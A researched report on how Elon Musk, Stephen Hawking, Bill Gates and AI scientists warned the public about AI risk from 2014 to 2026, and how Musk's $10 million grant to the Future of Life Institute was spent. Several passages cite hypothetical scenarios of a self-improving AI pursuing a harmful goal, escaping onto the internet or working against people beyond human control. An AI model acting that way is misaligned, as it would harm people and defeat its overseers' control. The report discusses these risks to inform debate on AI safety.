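# Elon Musk, Bill Gates and scientists as the public faces of AI risk

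## What did Musk and the scientists say about AI risk in 2014 and early 2015?

Since the 1960s a few mathematicians, computer scientists and philosophers have argued that a machine more intelligent than people could become impossible to control. For decades the public came across the idea mostly in science fiction. That changed in 2014, when famous people began repeating it in newspapers, on stage and on Twitter. Some were technology entrepreneurs, above all Elon Musk, who runs the car maker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX. Others were established scientists, of whom the physicist Stephen Hawking was by far the best known.

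An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. A *superintelligence* is an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. *AI safety research* is technical and policy work meant to keep AI systems reliable, controllable and beneficial. Very few people did this work in 2014.

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, brought these ideas together in his book *Superintelligence*, published in July 2014. He argued that a machine that overtook humans in general intelligence might quickly gain power over them, and that its intelligence would not guarantee goals that people could live with. He concluded that people had to work out how to control such a machine before anyone built it, because they might not get another chance if they failed the first time.

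### The Hawking essay, spring 2014

The first of the year's warnings, published before Bostrom's book, was a short essay by Hawking and three colleagues, prompted by the Hollywood film *Transcendence*. The blogger Wei was already quoting it on 22 April in *We should take Skynet seriously*, and a slightly different version appeared in the British newspaper The Independent as *Stephen Hawking*. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, was the only one of the four who worked in the field. The other co-signatories were two physicists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Max Tegmark and the Nobel laureate Frank Wilczek.

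They described the nearest dangers first. Armies were already considering weapons that choose and kill their own targets. Somewhat later, AI might bring the economy "both great wealth and great dislocation". They were most concerned about a more distant danger, that AI could surpass human intelligence. They argued that no law of physics prevents matter from being arranged to compute better than a human brain, and that a machine above the human level could redesign itself repeatedly, as the mathematician Irving Good had pointed out in 1965. Such a machine might outwit financial markets, manipulate leaders and develop weapons that people could not understand. They wrote that the effect of AI would depend in the short term on who controls it and in the long term on "whether it can be controlled at all".

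The scientists compared humanity to someone who is told by a superior alien civilisation that it will arrive in a few decades, and who replies that the lights will be on. They complained that hardly anyone outside four non-profit institutes did serious research on the problem. But they asked for very little, and proposed neither a law on superintelligence nor a slowdown in research. They also gave no probability of disaster.

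Two of the four institutes had ties to people who wrote the essay. Tegmark was president of the Future of Life Institute (FLI), founded that year. Hawking, Tegmark and Russell all sat on the advisory board of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge, as Moss (2014) noted when announcing the essay on a Cambridge University page. The biographical notes under the newspaper version mentioned neither connection. Their interest was mild, since none of them stood to get rich, but the essay was partly an appeal for their own circle.

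The newspaper's headline named only Hawking. In *Transcendence trailer*, a Swedish blog post, Haggstrom (2014) noted that this presentation made Hawking the group's front man. He guessed that Tegmark had started the project and written the piece, because it was so similar to an earlier text of Tegmark's. That guess is based on style, but it is consistent with Hawking's name being there for recognition. Readers who had never heard of Russell, the one signatory with professional standing in the field, had certainly heard of Hawking.

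### Musk's tweets and the spam filter

Musk came to the subject as an investor in Vicarious, a start-up aiming to build software that could think like a person. In June 2014 he told CNBC that he liked to "keep an eye on what's going on" in AI because he saw a potentially dangerous outcome, according to Live Science's *Elon Musk* (2014).

On 3 August he recommended Bostrom's book on Twitter and wrote that people needed to be "super careful" with AI, which was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". *Elon Musk Says Robots Could Be More Dangerous Than Nukes* (Pasick, 2014) also reproduces a second tweet, in which he hoped that humans were not merely "the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence", though he thought this "increasingly probable". (A boot loader is the small program that starts a computer's main software and is then no longer needed.) The nuclear comparison spread most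 widely. The Independent's headline, *Elon Musk says artificial intelligence is 'more dangerous than nukes'*, left out "potentially", though the reporter kept the word in the first sentence.

Neither tweet describes how the harm would come about. Musk described it in early October, in a conversation with the writer Walter Isaacson at a *Vanity Fair* conference in San Francisco. Geier (2014), in *Elon Musk says your spam filter might kill you*, quoted him describing a machine "involved in recursive self-improvement", meaning that it rewrites itself to become more capable, then uses the new capability to do so again. He said that if the machine's "utility function", the formal statement of what it is trying to maximise, is bad for humanity, the results will be bad too. His example was a program for eliminating spam e-mail that concludes the best method is to eliminate humans. He also conceded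 that he might read too much science fiction.

A month after Musk gave his spam filter example, Russell made nearly the same argument in a comment for Edge, an online forum for scientists and intellectuals. His example was a machine whose only goal is to make as many paper clips as possible and which starts converting all the matter it can reach. Russell also criticized AI researchers, which Musk had not done, for always treating the goal as something given to the machine from outside, so that a bad goal was never the AI system's fault. He thought they should stop excusing the system for bad goals. But he and Musk agreed almost completely on what the danger is.

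### The MIT answer of 24 October 2014

Musk made his most quoted remark about AI at the centenary of MIT's department of aeronautics and astronautics, a three-day event of lectures and panels that he attended as the head of SpaceX. According to SpacePolicyOnline's *Elon Musk*, a same-day account, the department head Jaime Peraire interviewed him for about half of a ninety-minute session, and the audience, many of them students, asked questions for the rest. They talked about landing rockets on a floating platform, colonies on Mars and whether humanity should spend more on Mars than on lipstick. The account mentions AI only in a closing list of "other topics", between space elevators and hyperloops.

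A little over an hour into the event, an audience member asked Musk whether he had plans to enter the field of AI, what he thought of it in general, and whether it was anywhere near "ready for primetime". Although nobody had asked about danger, Musk skipped his own plans and the state of the technology and went straight to the risk. The Daily Dot's *Elon Musk compares artificial intelligence research to 'summoning the demon'* has the fullest transcript.

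Musk began by saying that people should be very careful about AI and that, if he had to guess at our biggest existential threat, "it's probably that". He was "increasingly inclined to think that there should be some regulatory oversight", perhaps national and international, to make sure that "we don't do something very foolish". He then said, "With artificial intelligence we're summoning the demon", and reminded the audience of the stories in which a man with a pentagram and holy water is sure he can control it, adding, "Doesn't work out." When the questioner asked whether this ruled out taking HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, to Mars, Musk replied that HAL would be a puppy dog by comparison. A Live Science reporter in the room noted that Musk was so absorbed in the subject that he had to ask the next person to repeat her question.

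Musk hedged nearly everything he said before the line about the demon. He "had to guess", the threat was "probably" AI, he was "increasingly inclined" to favour oversight, and it was "maybe" for national and international bodies. The demon line has no hedge, which must be part of why people remember it. It can be read with the preceding sentence as an argument for oversight. The summoner is foolish because he trusts his own precautions, and outside supervision would make sense if the people building a technology were too sure of themselves. Russell and his co-signatories had raised the same doubt more calmly that spring, when they asked whether advanced AI could be controlled at all.

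Most headlines used Musk's demon remark or a variation on it. The Daily Dot kept the demon, as did *Time* in a short report by Kedmey (2014), *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like 'summoning the demon'*, and The Independent in a story that the Oxford Martin School reposted as *Tesla boss Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence development is 'summoning the demon'*. ITPro changed the demon to the devil in *Elon Musk describes AI as 'summoning the devil'*, and HotHardware used *Could It Be SATAN?!*. Live Science and International Business Times, in *Forget Islamist Militants Or Ebola*, put the "biggest existential threat" in their headlines but left out the "probably". The headline of The Christian Science Monitor's *Will the machines take over?* used neither phrase but indicated that Musk thought the answer was yes. None of these eight headlines contains the word "regulation" or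 "oversight". The sample is small and unsystematic, but it leans heavily towards the threat and away from regulation.

Further down in their articles, reporters varied more in how they treated the policy sentence. The Independent's reporter left it out but quoted the sentences on either side, about the threat and the demon. Live Science and The Daily Dot quoted it in full. Others turned Musk's "increasingly inclined" and "maybe" into a demand. Kedmey wrote that Musk had "called for an international regulatory framework", and the reporter for The Christian Science Monitor wrote that Musk had said governments need to begin regulating AI development.

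Musk did make the remark about the demon, and he presumably knew that it was vivid. But he said it once, at the end of an unprepared reply to a question about something else, and it came to be treated as his position. A later magazine profile, in a passage reprinted as ArtsJournal's *Why Elon Musk And Other Big Thinkers Are Worried About The Threat*, said his views on AI "first went viral" with the MIT talk, and included his remark about oversight along with the demon. TechRadar's much more recent *'With artificial intelligence, we are summoning the demon'* gives only the demon and the pentagram, as a quote of the day.

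### Objections on Edge, and Hawking on the BBC

By November people were responding to Musk and Hawking as a pair. Prompted by news reports about the two men, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier (2014), in *The Myth Of AI*, summed up their position as the cry that intelligent machines are an existential threat and "must be stopped". Neither had asked for that, since Hawking had co-signed a request for research and Musk had leaned towards oversight. Lanier objected that talk of superior machines draws attention away from nearer problems. If someone can print cheap drones that kill people, he argued, society has to deal with the drones whether teenagers, terrorists or an algorithm direct them. He also thought that the myth of autonomous AI hides the people whose work feeds it, such as translators, who aren't paid for the use of their texts in automatic translation.

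Replying to the sceptics on Edge, Russell granted that nobody had proved AI would end humanity, but said the case for concern needed only "a convincing argument pointing to a more-than-infinitesimal possibility", as quoted in CSER's *Stuart Russell argues for a new approach to AI risk* (2014). The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the problem, also defended the concern in *Three misconceptions in Edge.org's conversation on "The Myth of AI"* (2014). It complained that several participants had probably not read Bostrom yet, and described both Musk's and Hawking's comments as apparently "heavily informed" by his book. That is plainly right about Musk, who had told his followers to read it, but can be only partly right about Hawking, because his essay was published some months before the book.

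Musk also posted a comment on Edge, which disappeared within minutes. Business Insider's *ELON MUSK* preserved the text. Progress towards general AI was "incredibly fast", he wrote, and people without direct exposure to groups like DeepMind, the London AI laboratory that Google had bought that year, had no idea how fast. He expected a risk of "something seriously dangerous happening" within five years, "10 years at most". He wrote that the leading companies recognised the danger and believed they could keep a digital superintelligence from escaping onto the internet, but that this "remains to be seen". His holy water comparison had made the same point without a date or a company name. His estimate of five to ten years is the only firm timescale that Musk, Hawking or the other scientists put on the danger in these statements.

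On 2 December, Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race", his best-known sentence on AI. He was answering a question about his speech equipment, which Intel had just rebuilt with software from the keyboard company SwiftKey that learned to predict his next word. In the BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*, he said that such a system would redesign itself ever faster, and that humans, limited by slow biological evolution, could not keep up and "would be superseded". He thought the primitive forms of AI then in use had been very useful. The report does not include any prediction from him of when this might happen or any suggestion about what people should do.

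Like Musk at MIT, Hawking was asked about AI while discussing a machine he knew well. Musk had been talking about a rocket and Hawking about his speech synthesiser, and each replied with a sentence about the end of humanity that is remembered better than anything else he said that day. For a contrary view, the BBC turned to Rollo Carpenter, creator of the chatbot Cleverbot, who thought people would stay in charge for "a decently long time". Yet he too expected full AI within a few decades, and he accepted that a machine smarter than people might help them, ignore them or "conceivably" destroy them.

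### The open letter, January 2015

AI researchers then made a much quieter statement of their own, in an open letter that FLI published on 11 January 2015 with a list of research topics attached. More than 70 AI scientists and safety researchers had signed by that day, including the president of the field's main learned society and all three founders of DeepMind, according to CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015). The number of signatories later passed 8,000.

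The letter was milder than the headlines of 2014. It does not contain the words "extinction", "superintelligence" or "risk". The signatories observed that AI was progressing steadily and might help to end disease and poverty, and they wanted research on gaining the benefits while "avoiding potential pitfalls". Above all, they insisted that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". They called for work in economics, law and philosophy as well as computer security and formal methods, which are used to prove mathematically that a program behaves as specified. Some people still considered this "anti-AI", a label that Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) felt obliged to "vigorously contest" when they later published the research agenda attached to the letter as a paper, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*.

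The letter's mild wording attracted a broad range of signatories. Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook and later one of the best-known critics of existential-risk warnings, signed it, as did Bostrom. A signature therefore showed only that a researcher thought safety work worthwhile and timely, not that they feared for humanity. Nearly all of the first 35 names in the list of prominent signatories in Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) are of people working in AI. Musk is 37th and Hawking 46th. CIO's *Tech industry wants to develop AI, smart machines sensibly* put Hawking first and Musk second, under a line about AI "developing beyond human control". Later that month Musk gave FLI $10 million for the kind of research the letter described, as Galef's *January 2015 Newsletter* (2015) announced.

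### How the speakers differed

| Statement | Expertise in AI | Danger named | Timescale | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawking, Russell, Tegmark and Wilczek, spring 2014 | One AI researcher, three physicists | Weapons and economic upheaval, later loss of control over self-improving machines | "A few decades", in an analogy only | More research |
| Musk, August to November 2014 | Investor in AI companies, no research in the field | A self-improving system with a harmful goal | None at MIT; five to ten years in the deleted comment | Some oversight, national and perhaps international |
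| Hawking on the BBC, December 2014 | Physicist | AI that redesigns itself and supersedes humans | None | None |
| Open letter, January 2015 | Mostly AI researchers | Unspecified "pitfalls" | None | Research to make AI robust and beneficial |

Musk and the scientists differed less about the danger than the tone of the coverage suggested. They differed more about the remedy. The scientists wanted research, which costs money but doesn't require anyone to stop anything, while Musk, who had invested in AI companies, was the one who raised the idea of government oversight.

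Not all the scientists who warned about AI were experts in it. Russell had been working on how machines can make rational decisions since his thesis in the 1980s, as he explained in Quanta Magazine's *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2015). Hawking was a great physicist and a worldwide celebrity, but on AI he was a well-read outsider, much as Musk was. Journalists treated both men as authorities on AI because of their achievements in other fields. The Independent's reporter on the MIT talk wrote that Musk's warning had "particular weight" because of his record with PayPal, Tesla and SpaceX, none of which was then an AI company. Musk did claim some inside knowledge through his contact with laboratories, while Hawking had a scientist's reputation for impartiality.

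The two also belonged to the same small network. In its note on the MIT remarks, CSER mentioned that Musk had joined its advisory board some months earlier; Hawking, Russell and Tegmark were also members. Russell lectured for the centre in 2015, and Krakovna (2015) quoted the announcement of the lecture in *Stuart Russell on the long-term future of AI*. The announcement began with the "dire warnings" filling the news and named Hawking, Musk and Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, none of whom was an AI researcher. Gates had voiced concern of his own by then.

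## Where does Bill Gates stand, and how does he differ from Musk?

On 28 January 2015, Gates answered questions from Reddit users. One, beastcoin, asked how much of an existential threat machine superintelligence would be, and whether encrypting all internet activity might protect people by limiting what the machines could learn. Quartz's *Bill Gates joins Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking* reproduced the exchange, in which Gates answered the first question but not the second.

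"I am in the camp that is concerned about super intelligence," Gates wrote. He expected that machines would first do many jobs without being superintelligent, which "should be positive if we manage it well". "A few decades after that", they would be intelligent enough to be a concern. He agreed with "Elon Musk and some others" and did not understand why some people were unconcerned. In his five-sentence answer, he did not explain how a superintelligence would do harm. He also placed the danger much further off than Musk, who had put it five to ten years away in his deleted Edge comment.

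Gates had gone into more detail a week earlier, in an interview with the journalist Steven Levy for the online magazine Backchannel. He distinguished two threats. The first was that AI might replace workers too quickly. He did not expect this to be a dramatic problem within ten years but thought it might become one in twenty or thirty. The second, which would come later, was that a "strong" AI that controlled resources might have goals that conflicted with people's. He placed himself closer to Musk and to Bill Joy, a computer scientist who had called in 2000 for a halt to some research in robotics and genetics, than to Google. But unlike Joy, he did not want to "stop things or slow things down". Engadget's *Bill Gates doesn't get why we're not worried about super intelligent AI* included this remark alongside his Reddit answer on the day he gave that answer.

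Gates agreed with Musk about the danger but did not mention the regulatory oversight that Musk had leaned towards at MIT. He wanted the problem studied. In another interview that year, in Business Insider's *Bill Gates thinks super machines could eventually become smarter than humans*, he mentioned Musk's recent donation and a gift to Stanford from Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research, and thought there were "some serious efforts" to find out whether people could avoid the problem.

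Gates was also looking forward to the first stage. In the same Reddit session, he predicted that within ten years computers would be very good at vision, speech and translation, and that robots would pick fruit and move hospital patients (Design News, 2015). He praised Personal Agent, an assistant that Microsoft was developing to "remember everything and help you go back and find things".

### A third famous name

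Gates had named only Musk, but reporters added Hawking. Quartz's headline said Gates had joined both men "in saying artificial intelligence is scary", though he hadn't used the word "scary". TechRadar's *Scared of robots* acknowledged below its headline that he was more measured than Hawking. The Week's *Bill Gates* said he had called AI "a threat to humans". Business Insider misquoted him as being "super concerned about artificial intelligence", when he had used "super" to describe the AI.

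Other people added the frightening detail Gates had left out. The Fiscal Times called his opinion "somewhat surprising" and explained it using Musk's tweet and Bostrom's book, including Bostrom's example of a machine that is told to make people smile and paralyses their faces into a grin. A university course page, *Bill Gates on the dangers of A.I*, put his five sentences next to pictures of the Terminator and Ultron, the villain of an Avengers film.

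The Week also highlighted a split inside Microsoft, because Horvitz had said a few days earlier that he "fundamentally" did not believe AI presented any great risks. Gates contradicted him, but he also counted Horvitz's gift to Stanford among the serious efforts, so they disagreed more about how worried to be than about what to do.

Emerj's *All Bill Gates' Artificial Intelligence Quotes* found far fewer verifiable statements by Gates than by Musk, and criticized many articles for simply repeating Gates's Reddit answer. The earliest quote it lists is from 2013, when Gates told an Australian television audience that human-level judgement was a long way off and that AI would take "at least five times as long" as expected by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who is famous for his optimistic timelines.

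Gates made his fullest early argument in March 2015 at the Boao Forum in China, where he shared a stage with Musk and recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. He said evolution has given people a general-purpose learning algorithm, but it runs on a very slow computer with little memory, and people can exchange data only by talking. If someone put the same algorithm on silicon, he argued, it would be superhuman almost at once. He asked of those who saw no problem, "How can they not see what a huge challenge this is?" This was stronger than anything he wrote on Reddit, but people kept quoting the Reddit answer. A year later he took questions there again, and the World Economic Forum again presented him as agreeing with Musk and Hawking in the headline of its article, *Bill Gates on Reddit* (Hutt, 2016). By 2018 he was describing AI as "simply better software".

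### Against the pause, for the extinction statement

When AI became front-page news in 2023, Gates had much more at stake in it. He had worked with OpenAI, the laboratory that made ChatGPT, since 2016, and Microsoft had invested $13 billion in it, according to Fortune (2023). He had left Microsoft's board in 2020 but still owned part of the company.

In his March 2023 essay *The Age of AI has begun*, Gates credited books by Bostrom and Tegmark with shaping his thinking. He asked what would happen if a strong AI's goals conflicted with humanity's interests, and expected such questions to become more pressing over time. But he did not think the advances of the previous few months had made the control problem any more urgent, a point the forum post *GatesNotes* included in its summary.

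That same month FLI published its pause letter, which asked laboratories to stop training systems stronger than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Musk signed it. Gates rejected the idea because, as he is quoted in the headline of Pringle (2023), *'It won't solve the challenges'*. In May, however, Gates signed a one-sentence public statement, as Henshall (2023) reports in *Why Bill Gates Isn't Too Worried About the Risks of AI*. It said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", on a par with pandemics and nuclear war.

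Gates could sign the statement and still think a pause was useless, because the statement committed him to a ranking of dangers but not to any particular policy. In 2015 he had also been worried about superintelligence but against slowing down.

Henshall was writing about Gates's July 2023 essay, *The risks of AI are real but manageable*, which discusses five risks: deepfakes and misinformation, cyberattacks, lost jobs, bias and fabrication, and pupils who never learn to write. Gates covered only "risks that are already present, or soon will be", which excluded the risk in the statement he had just signed. His main argument was historical. "We've done it before," he wrote. The essay's opening, reprinted by OODA Loop, compares AI to the motor car. After the first crash, people introduced speed limits, safety standards and driving licences rather than banning cars.

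Henshall pointed out that Gates had a large financial stake in AI through Microsoft. That is a fair reason to read the essay carefully, but money can't fully explain his views. He already had his Microsoft fortune in 2015, when he worried publicly about superintelligence, and he still had a stake when he signed the extinction statement. In 2025, in Microsoft's *A conversation with Bill Gates*, he was optimistic about AI, telling his friend Brad Smith, the company's president, that there was "no upper bound to how good it gets".

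### The turn in 2026

Gates's tone changed during 2026. In his annual letter in January, he wrote that a non-government group using open-source AI to design a bioweapon was now a greater risk than a natural pandemic, according to Fortune (2026). He named disruption to jobs as the other main problem. In his August essay, *The choices we make about AI now are critical*, he asked for a plan to make sure that the good would outweigh the bad. In an abridged version, reposted as *Guest essay*, he called preparing for AI "the world's top priority" and dropped his argument from 2023. He now wrote that analogies to past innovations "are misleading" because no earlier technology spread so quickly or could substitute for human thought. The move from farm work to office work, he argued, took generations and created jobs that needed human minds.

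Gates also returned to a danger he had left out in 2023, writing that stronger AI models might start working against people and that "we could lose control", in a passage quoted in Slashdot's *Bill Gates Proposes Major Limits On AI Development*. But he gave more space to jobs, crime and children's development. He told Fried (2026), in *Bill Gates sounds the alarm on an AI transition*, that on the current course there was "a very high chance of a net negative outcome".

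The interviews that followed were harsher. In September Gates warned that AI was powerful enough to cause "a billion deaths" and that there had "never been a weapon as powerful" (Scribner, 2026, *Bill Gates warns AI is powerful enough to cause "a billion deaths"*). A few days later he told the journalist Ezra Klein that AI had crossed two thresholds early in the year, becoming able to help a bioterrorist and to power a crippling cyberattack. He called AI "the most dangerous thing that humans have ever gone near" and said that relying on the industry to regulate itself was "just insane" (Constantin, 2026, *'The most dangerous thing'*). For years Gates had warned about AI without apocalyptic language. He now uses it, although he still talks about weapons and death tolls, whereas Musk had talked about demons.

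On 11 October Gates warned that cyberattacks were the most imminent AI threat. He said the risk of AI "getting out of control" was still years away, and the immediate concern was "bad people" using existing systems without safeguards (Digital Journal, *Bill Gates warns cyberattacks most imminent AI threat*, 2026). He also rejected President Trump's view that AI companies could regulate themselves well enough to keep the world safe (The Express Tribune, *Bill Gates warns cyberattacks most imminent AI threat*, 2026). In December he said he would be "stunned" if any week in the next several years passed without a significant cyber event in the news. *Bill Gates warns major cyberattacks could become a weekly reality* (Bragg, 2026) also reports that he dismissed the idea of an "off switch", since hospitals and power grids would come to depend on the systems people wanted to switch off.

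Gates's timescale shortened mostly because he changed which danger he put first. In 2015 he expected a benign period of automation, followed decades later by a worrying superintelligence. In 2026 he thought the benign period had already become dangerous, through misuse and lost jobs. He also thought loss of control could be years away rather than decades, but it was not his main worry.

Gates changed his mind most about the remedy. In 2015 he wanted research, and in 2023 he trusted society to adapt. By August 2026 he wanted new national institutions, an international body with elements of nuclear inspection and aviation regulation, taxes on robots and AI use, and some jobs reserved for humans. He also told Klein that all AI models, including open-source ones, should have compulsory safeguards and monitoring. By December he was urging Congress to pass sweeping AI laws, according to *Bill Gates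 wants new Congress to make AI a top priority* (Fried, 2026). His 2026 proposals go well beyond the "some regulatory oversight" that Musk had suggested at MIT.

Gates's position on slowing AI has changed less than it seems. He wrote in August that he would "likely support" a credible plan to slow AI advances globally, but that he didn't expect one because the geopolitical and economic incentives were too strong. Fortune (2023) reported that he had opposed a pause that year because of what "bad guys" might do in the meantime. A pause that bound everyone would resolve that objection.

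### Gates as a comparison for Musk

Gates is the closest to a control case for Musk. Both were famous technology billionaires with no research record in AI, and both recommended the same book and feared the same kind of machine. But Musk co-founded OpenAI in 2015 and launched a second AI company, xAI, in 2023, while Gates founded no AI laboratory and his stake in the field was mainly through Microsoft. Until 2026, Gates also said nothing like Musk's line about summoning the demon.

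The coverage of January 2015 suggests that a billionaire could get an alarming headline without a vivid phrase. Gates wrote five mild sentences, and the press still described him as "scared of robots". But Gates himself had cited Musk, and the press treated his answer as news largely because he was joining a list that Musk and Hawking had started. Nobody can know how reporters would have handled the same five sentences if Gates had spoken before Musk and Hawking.

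Gates's later reception shows that someone who warns about AI can attract suspicion without owning an AI laboratory. In *Bill Gates Joins Regulation Chorus Despite Ties to AI Funding*, published in the right-wing magazine The New American, Dragu (2026) attacked him for his financial ties and mocked him as a software tycoon who had "moonlit as an alarmist climatologist and vaccinologist". This is one hostile article, but its grievances are about Gates and unrelated to Musk. Dragu attacked him even though he had told Fried that neither American party was being thoughtful about AI.

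The release of sex offender Jeffrey Epstein's e-mails in early 2026 revived attention to Gates's dealings with him. Gates pulled out of an AI conference in February, testified to a House committee for six hours in June, and conceded that he might be a flawed messenger, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Olson (2026) reported in *Scoop* that people Gates had consulted called his planned AI safety campaign a "comeback tour" meant to repair his reputation. Gates thought that his contacts, money and standing in technology could still do good, and told one of the people he had consulted, "I can reach CEOs on this better than you can."

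If the public trusted Gates more or less than Musk on AI, the reason might be his association with Jeffrey Epstein, his work on vaccines, his history at Microsoft, or that he had spoken about AI less often. None of the coverage measured what readers believed before and after they heard from either man. To isolate Musk's effect, a researcher would have to show people the same warning attributed to different people.

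## What did Musk's $10 million for AI safety research pay for?

Musk's pledge to FLI paid for most of a round of 37 research grants in 2015 and all of a second round of ten in 2018. Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker, shared the cost of the first round and regarded it as the first formal call for research proposals on AI safety.

### From Puerto Rico to 37 teams

In early January 2015 FLI brought 79 people to Puerto Rico for three days of talks about the future of AI. Musk attended, but Jaan Tallinn, the Skype co-founder who had helped to start both FLI and CSER, paid for the whole meeting, according to the Future of Life Institute's *2015 Annual Report* (2016). The open letter and its list of research topics came out of this meeting. FLI published the letter on 11 January, and four days later Musk pledged $10 million. *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (Siegel, 2015)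 reprinted the announcement, in which Musk pointed to "all these leading AI researchers" who considered safety important and said that he agreed with them.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) opened the competition on 22 January with about $6 million in grants. Its call for proposals, *Grants RFP Overview* (2015), was much blunter than the letter. It described human-level AI as potentially "the biggest event in human history" and warned that it "might also be the last", repeating almost word for word the Hawking essay of the previous spring. Researchers at universities and other non-profit institutions could ask for roughly $100,000 to $500,000 for a project, or up to $1.5 million for a policy centre. FLI would fund work on making AI more reliable or more beneficial, but not work aimed at making it more capable. It also wanted research too speculative or long-term for the usual American funders,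 such as the National Science Foundation and the military research agency DARPA.

Applicants had less than six weeks to submit a first proposal. About 300 applied, requesting some $100 million in total, and reviewers invited roughly the strongest quarter to write full proposals by 17 May. A panel decided the awards in late June, and on 1 July FLI named 37 winners, about one applicant in eight. Musk had no part in choosing them under the published procedure. FLI sent its recommendations to a fund at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which paid the grants.

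Awkwardly, some of the winners were also advisers to FLI. Russell and Francesca Rossi, an AI researcher at the University of Padova, sat on its scientific advisory board and won the two largest project grants. Bostrom, also on the board, led the winning bid for the policy centre. FLI used expert reviewers, and Russell would have been a strong candidate in any competition on this subject. But so few people cared about AI safety in 2015 that the same people were advisers, organisers and winners.

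### Following the dollars

FLI announced "about $7 million" in awards, to come from Musk and Open Philanthropy over three years. Open Philanthropy gave $1,186,000, which leaves roughly $5.8 million from Musk. FLI's figures for the total differ. Its 2015 annual report gives $7.1 million, but the 37 grants listed there add up to $6,704,830. A later FLI page, *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, gives $6.5 million. Some grants may have shrunk between recommendation and payment.

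Musk had pledged more than this round could use. In the July announcement, *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*, Kumar (2015) wrote that FLI would spend "the remaining $4M" on whichever areas turned out to be most promising. Three years later, FLI gave half of that, $2 million, to ten teams working on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can handle the full range of tasks people can. *$2 Million Donated to Keep Artificial General Intelligence Beneficial and Robust* (Conn, 2018) confirmed that both rounds came from the original pledge.

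| | Using the announced total | Using the list of grants |
|---|---|---|
| First round, 2015 | $7.0 million | $6.7 million |
| Open Philanthropy's share | $1.2 million | $1.2 million |
| Musk's share | $5.8 million | $5.5 million |
| Second round, 2018, all from Musk | $2.0 million | $2.0 million |
| Musk's total for both rounds | $7.8 million | $7.5 million |
| Rest of the $10 million | $2.2 million | $2.5 million |

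Between $2.2 million and $2.5 million of the pledge is unaccounted for. Some of it may have paid for peer review, conferences or staff, or the Future of Life Institute (FLI) may have kept it for later. FLI's annual reports for 2015 to 2018 break down spending by purpose, not by donor, so they don't show what happened to this money.

FLI paid out the first-round money in yearly instalments. The shares of its budget that went to AI research projects from 2015 to 2017 add up to about $6 million, which shows that most of the first-round money was spent.

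The median grant was $125,000, often for three years' work. The average was higher, at about $190,000, because the policy centre alone received $1.5 million of the $7 million shared among 37 teams. When Open Philanthropy reviewed the programme a year and a half in, its staff were surprised at how cheap many projects were. A typical three-year project cost around $60,000 a year, less than they would have expected a single graduate student to cost.

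FLI had encouraged small budgets, telling finalists by e-mail that a $250,000 project was much more likely to succeed than a $500,000 one, and a $100,000 project more likely still. GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) quotes the e-mail in a footnote. Ten of the 32 project grants were for less than $100,000, the approximate minimum given in the call. Some strong applicants from leading institutions withdrew between the two stages, and Open Philanthropy suspected that the pressure on budgets was one reason. It also thought this might explain why deep learning, the technique behind most of the later progress in AI, was under-represented among the winners.

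### What the teams studied

Russell's group at Berkeley received $342,727, the largest project grant, to study how a machine could work out what people value. A programmer who writes down a goal is likely to leave something out, as Russell's paper clip example had shown, so he wanted the machine to infer the goal by watching what people do. In 2016 he and three colleagues published a method called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. In it, a person and a robot both do well only if the person's goal is met, but the robot doesn't know the goal at the start. This gives the robot a reason to observe the person and the person a reason to teach it.

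Owain Evans at Oxford received $227,212 to work on a problem with that approach, which is that people often act against their own wishes. They procrastinate, for example, and plan routes less well than Google Maps does. A machine that took all their behaviour at face value would wrongly infer that they wanted to be late. Evans set out to write algorithms that allow for such failings when inferring what someone wants.

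Manuela Veloso of Carnegie Mellon University received $200,000 to make robots explain their actions. Her group already had mobile service robots, and she wanted people to be able to ask one why it had done something and correct it if necessary. The team developed a method it called "verbalization", in which a robot turns the record of its journey into a spoken or written account. Settings vary the kind of account it gives.

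Heather Roff, then at the University of Denver, received $136,918 to study autonomous weapons. Diplomats and campaigners were asking for "meaningful human control" over such weapons, and her project examined what that phrase should mean.

AI Impacts, a small project that Katja Grace ran at MIRI, received $49,310 to investigate when human-level AI might arrive and whether it would come suddenly. The researchers compared the computing power of the brain with that of supercomputers and searched the history of other technologies for abrupt jumps. Grace (2015) explained in *New funding for AI Impacts* that the grant, with another $8,700 from Bostrom's institute, was enough to employ one part-time researcher until September 2016.

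The biggest award, $1.5 million, went to a joint research centre on AI policy at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and CSER in Cambridge. Shead (2015), in *Future of Life*, wrote that the money came from Open Philanthropy, but the University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) credited both Musk and Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy cannot have paid for the centre alone, because its entire contribution was $314,000 less than the centre cost. Musk probably paid for most or all of it, since Open Philanthropy intended its money for project proposals that would otherwise have gone unfunded. Shead also described the centre as additional to the 37 projects, but FLI's list reaches 37 only if the centre is included.

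Several other grants dealt with nearer-term problems. Michael Wellman at Michigan received $200,000 to study the threat AI poses to financial markets, and Michael Webb at Stanford received $76,318 to study tax and subsidy policy as machines take over more work. Thomas Dietterich at Oregon State received $200,000 to work on systems that detect situations their designers did not anticipate, and then act cautiously or ask for help.

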